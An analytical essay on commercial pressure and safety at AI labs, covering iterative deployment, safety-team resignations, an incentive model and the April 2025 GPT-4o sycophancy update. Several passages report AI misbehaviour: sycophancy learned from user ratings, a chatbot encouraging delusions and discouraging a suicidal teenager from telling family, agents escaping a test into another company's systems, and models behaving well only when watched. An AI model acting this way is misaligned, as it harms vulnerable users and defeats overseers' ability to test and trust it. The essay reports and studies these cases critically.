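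Wide use of a model can expose rare mistakes that a lab's own tests would probably miss. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one message out of every 100 million. A lab that tests it on a million messages has only about a 1% chance of seeing the mistake. ChatGPT's users, who sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, would encounter it about 26 times a day. But this helps only if someone notices those 26 messages among the 2.6 billion, and if the harm from 26 such mistakes is tolerable.

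In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for present models, with precautions, but says it works "if and only if" the lab also uses it to find out when to stop. He also distinguishes models a lab runs on its own computers, which it can switch off, from models it publishes for anyone to download, which it can't take back.

In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made the related point that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. Lessons from one system may not apply to the next if the two differ a lot. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was harsher, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the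 public".

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model exposed faults that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and strengthened its safeguards before restoring access. The case supports gradual release, but OpenAI learned these lessons before it had sold the model to anyone.

The public launch of ChatGPT is a doubtful example for a different reason. Mowshowitz argues that it mainly set off a rush of spending on AI, brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. OpenAI may have learned something about safety from the launch, but the launch also showed its rivals that there was a market.

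### The argument over GPT-2

OpenAI illustrated its change of mind with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared misuse, and many academics accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. OpenAI released progressively larger versions during the year and the full model in November, and no great harm followed.

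In its 2025 statement, OpenAI presents this as caution that made sense only if one expected a sudden jump. It describes treating the systems of the time with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Mowshowitz quotes an apparently earlier wording that calls the caution "disproportionate".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2's release. He praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting history. He said nobody had based the release decision on an expectation of sudden progress. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each stage, and many security experts had thanked the company. He saw GPT-2's release as an early case of iterative deployment, the policy that OpenAI was now contrasting with that release.

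Brundage's larger worry was about the burden of proof. He thought the passage treated concerns as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that the rule would otherwise be to "just keep shipping". That would be a serious change, because people who urge caution before a release can rarely prove that it will cause harm. Most of the evidence they lack could come only from the release itself.

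Brundage has the better case on the history, because the staged release is documented. The harmless outcome doesn't prove that the caution was a mistake. As Mowshowitz argues, nobody knew in advance what the full model would do, and OpenAI released it in steps to find out while it could still stop.

Brundage's charge about the burden of proof depends more on how one reads the passage. Elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it may limit some future models to trusted users. Nolan notes that OpenAI didn't mention "staged deployment", but limiting a model to trusted users is much the same idea. These passages allow for caution but don't specify how much evidence a worried employee would need to delay a launch.

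### When safety makes a better product

Beyond the argument that sales pay for safety, some researchers make the stronger claim that the same work can improve both safety and usefulness. OpenAI's statement includes the aim of learning how to optimise safety and capability "under a unified objective".

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic evidence, an experiment at OpenAI. The experiment started with GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what people wanted. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests.

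To build InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a scoring model on these rankings and used it to improve GPT-3 further. Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's developer service, so the product supplied much of the material for the research.

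Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed, so a company selling a language model could greatly improve its product at little extra cost.

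Anthropic argued in 2023 that such training "really" was safety research, even though it also makes money. Later methods such as Constitutional AI built on this training. If alignment work makes models more valuable to customers, other developers have a commercial reason to do more of it.

InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 only in some respects. It showed no significant improvement on tests of bias, and it produced more offensive text than GPT-3 when users asked for such text. A model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT would usually follow an instruction even if the result could cause harm.

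The experiment is even weaker evidence about risks that raters cannot see. Suppose two answers contain code, and one has a security flaw that the rater doesn't notice. If the answers otherwise look equally good, raters will choose each about half the time, and the scoring model will learn nothing about the flaw. If the flawed code looks tidier, the scoring model will learn to reward it. Anthropic raised this problem in 2023. It warned that people might give good marks to misleading advice, and compared people supervising a very capable model to a novice trying to spot a chess grandmaster's bad moves.

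Human ratings are a good way to find faults that annoy people, which are also the faults a company has the strongest commercial reason to fix. But a model that behaved well only when its inputs suggested it was being watched would get the same ratings as one that always behaved well.

### Does safety research inside labs mainly help them sell?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk think that with InstructGPT, safety researchers removed an obstacle to the AI race they wanted to slow down. Language models had been powerful but awkward. Training on human feedback made them pleasant enough to sell to the public, and the sales paid for larger models.

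These critics also argue that a well-known safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers and persuade lawmakers that strict rules are unnecessary. Its members may have little power, they say, because the models change faster than the team can study them. In most industries, according to the critics, engineers first decide what a machine is for and who will use it, and then make it safe for that purpose. They say a lab that sells one model for nearly every purpose has skipped that first step and asks its safety staff to make up for it afterwards.

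People who defend working inside labs reply that the models will exist either way, and that it is better to have worried people there. Those people can see what a lab is doing, argue with colleagues, and warn the public if necessary. For example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, spoke at the November protest, but he had to leave the company first. We also can't tell from one resignation how often staff change a decision from within.

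Both sides are too general, because there are different kinds of safety research. Anthropic distinguishes between developing methods that make models behave better and testing whether those methods work. The critics are most persuasive about the methods, which usually improve the product as well. They are much less persuasive about the tests, which customers rarely notice and which may produce results a lab doesn't want.

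Anthropic accepted in 2023 that such results were possible. It wrote that if making advanced AI safe proved nearly impossible, its job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop developing it. Matuschak's main criticism was that the company didn't discuss the incentives of the founders, funders and employees who would have to sound that alarm. Those incentives have since grown, and NPR puts the combined shareholding of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion. Most of that value depends on the company continuing to build and sell more capable models.

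## The view that commercial pressure pushes research and safety to second place

Jan Leike worked on InstructGPT, which showed how alignment research could improve a product. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, later led the company's Superalignment team, whose task was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote on X that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

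*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Leike had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including security, monitoring and alignment. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of what the company had secured. When the team's leaders left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups.

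Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, they wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They said they didn't yet know when future models would meet the company's standard for release, "and it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". This was a real commitment about launches, but they did not respond to the complaint about computing power. A lab can delay a launch and still give its long-term safety researchers too little computing power.

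Sutskever, by contrast, wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, "that is both safe and beneficial". The two people who knew most about the team's treatment gave nearly opposite public verdicts in the same week. Sutskever may have been trying to be diplomatic, since he had taken part in the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman six months earlier.

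### Sharma and Robinson

Mrinank Sharma's reasons for leaving Anthropic in February 2026 are much less clear. He had led its Safeguards Research team, which studied how to reduce the risks of AI misuse. He published his farewell letter to colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic*. "The world is in peril", he wrote, because of a whole series of connected crises, not only AI or biological weapons. He wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, whether in himself, in society or at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

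Sharma didn't explain what these pressures were, and he never mentioned products, revenue or investors. He praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions and was proud that his defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism had gone into use.

Journalists supplied details that Sharma's letter left out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* presents the letter as a sign that growing commercialisation is forcing Anthropic into compromises. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) describes pressures on the safety team in particular, though Sharma wrote about the organisation as a whole. Either reading could be right. Sharma discussed the pressures at greater length in two internal documents, which confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing. Anthropic told CNN (2026)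 that it was grateful for his research, and that he was not its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

David Robinson made a much fuller argument when he left OpenAI, in his October 2026 Atlantic essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its safety framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He probably knew its release process as well as almost anyone outside the company's leadership.

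Robinson criticized OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his remark that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He accepted that the method had worked for ChatGPT, but argued that a company that finds its faults this way is certain to fail from time to time, and that those failures grow as the systems become more capable.

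A lab could get steadily better at safety and still do more damage every year. If improved safeguards halve the number of failures, but more capable models make a typical failure ten times as harmful, total harm rises fivefold. Improving safety through trial and error stops working altogether if a single failure is so bad that nobody gets the chance to learn from it.

Robinson thought that labs should operate more like nuclear power stations, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather breathless account of his essay in the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that he could not recall meeting any colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of preventing plane crashes, reactor meltdowns or the collapse of a financial system. He wanted labs to learn from people with such experience and, before building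 anything much more capable, to develop ways of making sure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching. He had concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and said, "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, OpenAI also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and improving its live monitoring of models. That same week, OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests.

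The shelved launch is good evidence for OpenAI's reply, but holding back a product doesn't prevent failures that happen before release. In one of Robinson's examples, from the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In a later case, a monitoring system raised an alarm, but nobody stopped the training run for two and a half hours.

These examples also complicate the case against commercial pressure. Nobody had bought the models, and Robinson put much of the blame on Silicon Valley's confidence that it can fix any problem afterward. A lab with no customers could have the same habit. Commercial pressure probably makes the habit worse, because staff always preparing for the next launch have little time to redesign how they work. Robinson complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

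### What a resignation can prove

Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, treated the departures of Leike, Sutskever and several colleagues as strong evidence that the company had stopped supporting their work. Salib, a law professor, wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for someone who feared advanced AI, because it had the most capable models to study and a great deal of money, and its staff would be among the first to see if something went badly wrong. Salib argued that people with those fears would not have given this up if the company still supported their work. If the work had merely become unnecessary, Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to well-paid jobs making models more capable.

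This argument assumes that Leike and Sutskever had nowhere better to go, but Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and Sutskever announced his own company the following month. A researcher might leave a lab that supports safety work fairly well for one that supports it better. Leike's move is some evidence about OpenAI, but Anthropic was selling a chatbot too, so he evidently did not think that selling products made safety work impossible.

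The departures now look like a sign of a larger split, although Axios suggested in 2024 that they might be the last protest against OpenAI's strategy of speed. Fortune (2024), reporting on the loss of staff working on AGI safety, named eight more researchers who had left by August. In 2026, people leaving Anthropic made similar complaints. Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would be too damaging. Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

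Commercial pressure could explain complaints that appear first at one successful lab and then at another. But there may be a simpler explanation. Anthropic hired many people who were already worried about AI, and such people are likely to become more worried as the models improve, however the company is run.

Most employees don't write public letters at all. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the vast majority of staff threatened to quit unless he came back. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that their shares stood to be worth millions of dollars if the company did well. Some people who take the risks seriously have chosen to stay at a lab or join one:

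- The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Openness on OpenAI*, wrote that after Leike left he would spend his remaining months at the company doing what he could for safety.
- Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained a move from a charitable funder to help shape Claude's character.
- Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic's safety staff in early 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, as Hawley (2026) reported in *A 'World in Peril'*.

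The public hears much less about these decisions than about angry departures. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Carlsmith's post went to Anthropic's communications staff before publication, though Carlsmith was speaking personally.

Money can distort the testimony in both directions. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 爱范儿, quotes readers of Robinson's essay who wanted anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. It is easier to have scruples once you are rich, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Coxon gave up shares to leave Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in 2024, was prepared to lose shares that made up 85% of his family's wealth so that he could criticise the company.

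Kokotajlo faced that choice because OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to disparage the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew the threat to take back shares after journalists reported it. The commentator Gwern claims that as of July 2025 the company could still stop former staff from selling their shares, which would give them nearly as strong a reason to keep quiet.

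Ordinary confidentiality also hides the details outsiders would need to check a complaint. Platformer noted that the 13 current and former lab employees who signed an open letter in June 2024 gave very few specifics, which the signatories blamed on their confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo's one concrete example in the press concerned Microsoft's testing of GPT-4, and Microsoft denied it at the time. Current staff have good reason to be careful, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the week of Robinson's essay for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

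Other former employees withhold details by choice. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind because getting papers approved had become much harder, but he shared the specifics only with colleagues. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) warned readers that he had held a junior role for a short time and was writing from memory. He chose emotionally intense moments partly because he could share them without breaking the spirit of his agreements. Accounts by former employees give outsiders feelings and general impressions because those are what the writers can safely publish.

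The three accounts therefore deserve different weight. Leike made a specific claim about the computing power available to a team he ran, and his former bosses had a chance to deny it but didn't. Robinson knew the release process in detail, though his claim that OpenAI lacks expertise from other industries depends on whom he happened to meet. Sharma's letter is good evidence that a senior researcher was unhappy, but we can learn very little from it about why.

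None of them could show that safety would have done better at a lab under less commercial pressure. Showing that requires some idea of how commercial rewards change what people work on. Platformer described a pattern in which a technology company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and supports them for a while, but executives lose interest as commercial incentives take over. Some of the staff then protest in public, and the company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer found that versions of this had happened at Meta and Google before it happened at OpenAI.

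### An economic model of neglect

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a general form of the problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), in which an employee has several tasks and some are much easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, they may spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear speech. A bonus for one task can thus harm another that the employer also cares about. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary with no bonus can be better, even when the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

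A simplified version fits an AI lab. A team chooses how much effort to put into products, x, and how much into safety, y. It receives a reward of w for each unit of product effort and v for each unit of safety effort. These rewards include pay, but also promotion, praise from the boss and the satisfaction of doing something worthwhile. Effort is tiring and becomes more so as the team does more of it. The team chooses x and y to maximise

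wx + vy − (x² + y²)/2 − cxy

The last term links the two tasks. If c is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, as when both need the same engineers in the same week. If c is negative, work on one makes the other easier, and if c is zero, it has no effect on how hard the other is. In the model, c must be between −1 and 1.

At the best choice, a little more effort on either task must bring a reward equal to its cost. This gives two equations:

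w = x + cy

v = y + cx

Substituting the first into the second gives

y = (v − cw)/(1 − c²)

In this example, the reward for product work rises from w = 1 to w = 1.5, while the reward for safety stays at v = 1.

| Link between the tasks | Safety effort when w = 1 | Safety effort when w = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They compete (c = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| No link (c = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| They help each other (c = −0.5) | 2 | 2.33 |

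When the tasks compete, a larger reward for products halves safety effort, and if w rose to 2, the team would do no safety work. The team still cares as much about safety, because v is the same in both columns. Robinson described OpenAI in a similar way. He called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", but thought the company was not taking enough care.

When the tasks complement each other, the same change increases safety work. So the dispute over whether sales support safety or crowd it out is partly about the sign of c.

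The commercial effect of safety work probably depends on the kind of work. InstructGPT's training was commercially useful because it made the model more pleasant to use as well as less likely to make things up. Protection against data leaks is probably useful too, at least where business customers insist on it. Leike's team had a net commercial cost, because it needed chips that OpenAI could otherwise use to train or run products, and customers had no use for its results. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons will usually have a net cost as well, since it costs money to run and will sometimes refuse a chemistry student's legitimate question.

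The value of c can also depend on the time frame. Over several years, a lab can hire more people and buy more chips, and its product and safety staff can learn from each other. In the last two weeks before a launch, it has to rely on the staff it already has. A company might therefore honestly report that safety and products are generally compatible, while its safety staff find that they conflict whenever a deadline is near.

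The model leaves out the main argument for sales, which is that revenue pays for more staff and computing power. We can add this by assuming that the growth in sales halves the cost of all effort. In the case where the tasks compete, safety effort then rises from 0.33 back to 0.67, its level before sales grew. But product effort has meanwhile risen from 0.67 to 2.67, so safety's share of the total has fallen from a half to a fifth.

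A lab could also offset the larger product reward by raising the reward for safety. With c = 0.5, increasing v from 1 to 1.25 brings safety effort back to 0.67. But a lab can't count the catastrophes it has prevented the way it counts subscribers, and this difference in how easily work can be measured is the problem that interested Holmström and Milgrom. If the lab pays a bonus for the number of safety tests its models pass, staff may well write easier tests.

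They also suggested that an employer could give the easily measured tasks to some people and the other tasks to different people, and reward each group in its own way. In the example, a separate team that does only safety work would choose y = 1, whatever the lab pays for products. This raises safety effort from 0.33 if the tasks compete but lowers it from 2.33 if they help each other, so the case for separation also depends on c.

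### Keeping research apart from products

Sutskever took the separation of research from commercial work further in June 2024, when he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person, and the founders promised to work on "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They wrote that their business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever said the company would do nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence.

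This arrangement removes the incentive to release products from daily work, but other reasons to hurry remain. The founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Their investors presumably expect to get their money back eventually, and a lab that hopes to be first still has to watch its rivals. Robinson would not have been satisfied with a company that had no customers but tested its models carelessly.

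Sutskever had become less certain about the plan by November 2025, when he discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He still saw an advantage in staying out of the market, where competition forces a company into difficult trade-offs. But he said the company might release something earlier, because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because it would be useful for the world to see powerful AI at work. People find it hard to prepare for something they can only read about. He added that the company would have released its system gradually even under the original plan, so the question was what to release first.

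This is a substantial change from doing nothing else until the end, and it brings Sutskever closer to OpenAI's view that society needs time to adapt. The person most committed to a lab without products had come to see a drawback in having none, though this doesn't show that the original idea was wrong.

Meta tried a milder form of separation. In 2013, when it was still called Facebook, it set up a research unit called FAIR under Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks. Its researchers could choose long-term problems and publish what they found. They produced PyTorch, a free software toolkit that much of the AI industry uses to build models. Facebook's advertising paid for FAIR, so the unit didn't need to earn money.

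ChatGPT changed FAIR's position within Meta. In February 2023 FAIR researchers released LLaMA, a language model that competed well with much larger ones. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created a separate group to put generative AI into the company's products. That group took over later versions of LLaMA, which was FAIR's most commercially useful work. Two of the researchers behind LLaMA soon left to help found Mistral, a French AI company.

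Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, announced in April 2025 that she was leaving. That month Fortune reported that some insiders saw the unit as "dying a slow death". LeCun disagreed and called the changes "a new beginning". Later events have mostly fit the insiders' view. That summer Meta placed FAIR inside a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run a company that supplied AI training data. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team building its most advanced models. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company.

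Meta's FAIR lab is fairly good evidence that separate research can lose priority when a commercial race begins. It lasted about a decade while Meta had no pressing use for its results, then declined once Meta badly wanted language models as a product. Its separate budget and manager did not protect it, because the same chief executive controlled both research and product. OpenAI's long-term researchers similarly depend on Altman.

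FAIR's example is much weaker evidence about safety, because a lab can protect curiosity-driven research very well and still do little safety work. Most of FAIR's work was not meant to prevent catastrophes, and LeCun has long argued that fears of AI wiping out humanity are exaggerated.

The most obvious objection to separation is that research needs funding. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by the time of the interview. That is a very large sum for a company with no product, but Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-notice computing power alone in one quarter of 2026. Richer companies can also hire people away. Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in the summer of 2025, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company.

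Sutskever replied that the gap is smaller than it looks. Other labs use much of their computing power to answer customers' questions, and many of their staff work on sales and product features, so much less is left for research than the totals suggest. He has a point, particularly if the next advance depends on a new idea that researchers can test on a modest scale. His argument is weaker if progress depends on training ever larger models, or if investors lose patience before the idea arrives. LeCun's company raised about $1 billion in March 2026, so investors will still fund research without a product if the founder is famous enough. An unknown researcher with a good plan for testing whether models hide their intentions cannot count on such funding.

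The other objection, which is also the rationale for iterative deployment, is that a lab without users has less to learn from. Patel raised this with Sutskever, saying that engineers made aircraft safer mainly by putting them into service, studying the crashes and correcting the faults, rather than by thinking about safety.

The history of aviation also gives Robinson some support. A manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before its aircraft carries paying passengers, and investigators independent of the airline examine what goes wrong afterwards. The industry learns from use, but it does not rely on passenger flights to reveal basic structural faults.

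A lab can also get some experience without selling anything, by letting its own staff use a model or inviting outside testers to attack it. OpenAI found serious faults in one of its models through limited internal use. But a small research company has few employees, and they are probably much more careful and much more alike than a billion members of the public. They are unlikely to discover, for instance, how a chatbot treats a lonely fourteen-year-old. They might have more success finding out whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching, because that depends more on controlled experiments and access to the model's internal workings than on a large number of users.

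## Whether users' approval is a safe guide for a chatbot

A lab with hundreds of millions of users can collect a great deal of feedback to train its models on. In April 2025 OpenAI used some of this feedback to train an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. A small group of users tried the update and liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Three days later the company began to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of truth or their own interests.

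### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of the mistake. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, engineers tried out many small changes to the training separately and combined the promising ones into a single model. That model then went through several checks:

- Offline evaluations score the model on fixed sets of questions, without any users.
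- In "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves.
- Safety tests look mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and also cover questions about subjects such as suicide.
- A small A/B test records users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of answers, and their patterns of use.

The April update changed the model's memory of its users, the freshness of its data and its use of feedback, partly by adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had a sensible reason for adding the signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

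The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. But some staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Fortune pointed out that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter people. The company gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

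OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started to restore an older version.

Users' clicks favoured the update during the test, but their complaints helped get it withdrawn within days. One likely reason is that flattery is pleasant at first but becomes tiresome with repetition. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Complaints also contain more information than clicks. Anyone who sees a screenshot of ChatGPT praising an absurd business idea can tell what is wrong, whereas a thumbs-up looks the same whether the answer was useful or merely flattering.

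OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its staff's hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates.

### How the rewards can favour flattery

Some invented numbers show how an extra reward signal could have this effect. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and the model can give either a frank answer or a flattering one. The main reward, which stands for accuracy and the lab's other standards, is 0.8 for the frank answer and 0.6 for the flattering one. User ratings are 0.5 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If user ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are

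frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

These are equal when w is one third. Above that, the flattering answer wins.

| Weight on user ratings (invented example) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The example also shows how changes that look harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose one team gives user ratings a weight of 20%. Another team adds a signal, also weighted at 20%, that rewards answers for fitting what the model remembers about the user, and this signal scores the two answers just as users do. Each team tests its own change and finds that the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. When the lab combines the changes, they carry 40% of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI suspected something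 similar, since each of its changes had looked beneficial alone.

Real training is less abrupt. Flattery would probably creep in gradually as the weight rose.

An A/B test that counts thumbs-up clicks is unlikely to catch problems caused by training a chatbot for users' approval, because it measures that same approval. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an update pleases most users but badly harms one in 2,000. In a test on 20,000 people, it would harm about ten. Even if all ten switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, and a small rise in approval among the other users would outweigh that.

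### The New York Times investigation

In November 2025 the New York Times published a much less comfortable account, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

Four employees said that the April version, known inside the company as HH, had won its A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Three said that before the launch, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up an internal messaging channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both could be true if the team discussed the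 problem but never formally reported it. But if the three employees are right, OpenAI had more than a vague sense of the problem before the launch.

The withdrawal was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman had just posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the investigation, the company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

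OpenAI had already been training on users' preferences for some time. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quoted by the blogger ziyunli in a post of the same name, reports that ChatGPT asked users to choose between pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on the results. Early versions trained this way did not get noticeably better at science or reasoning on internal tests, but people liked them. OpenAI kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

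Other warnings came even earlier. In 2020 OpenAI's safety staff looked into Replika, a chatbot companion app that used the company's technology, and found that some users had become emotionally dependent on their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the Times that harm to some users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

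The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, talked with it about suicide for weeks before he took his own life. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

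In August 2025 OpenAI released its next standard model, GPT-5, which it had made less validating. In October Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's internal messages. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The goals in a linked memo included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Two months earlier, Turley had said publicly that OpenAI looked at whether people returned over several months, but this goal was to increase a daily count in less than three months.

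### What is known about the cause

OpenAI admits that before the launch it added a reward based on users' clicks, and that it overruled its testers' doubts because users liked the model.

The cause of the flattery is a little less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The Times reported that staff later examined HH and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The system prompt is another possible cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained the prompt, which told the model to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI first changed the system prompt, so instructions evidently affected the behaviour, but better instructions can also suppress a habit that training produced. Both causes may have contributed, and neither OpenAI nor the Times describes an experiment that removed one possible cause at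 a time.

We know much less about whether flattery caused the crises. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of them, and Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before OpenAI released HH. Any broader explanation has to involve GG and perhaps GPT-4o as a whole. Some of ChatGPT's users will have a mental health crisis every month, whatever software they use, and reporters who look for such cases will find them. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the fifty cases would have happened anyway.

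But in several cases the link goes beyond timing, because the chatbot itself supplied or encouraged the false belief. That is fairly good evidence that the chatbot made some people worse, but it doesn't show how often this happened.

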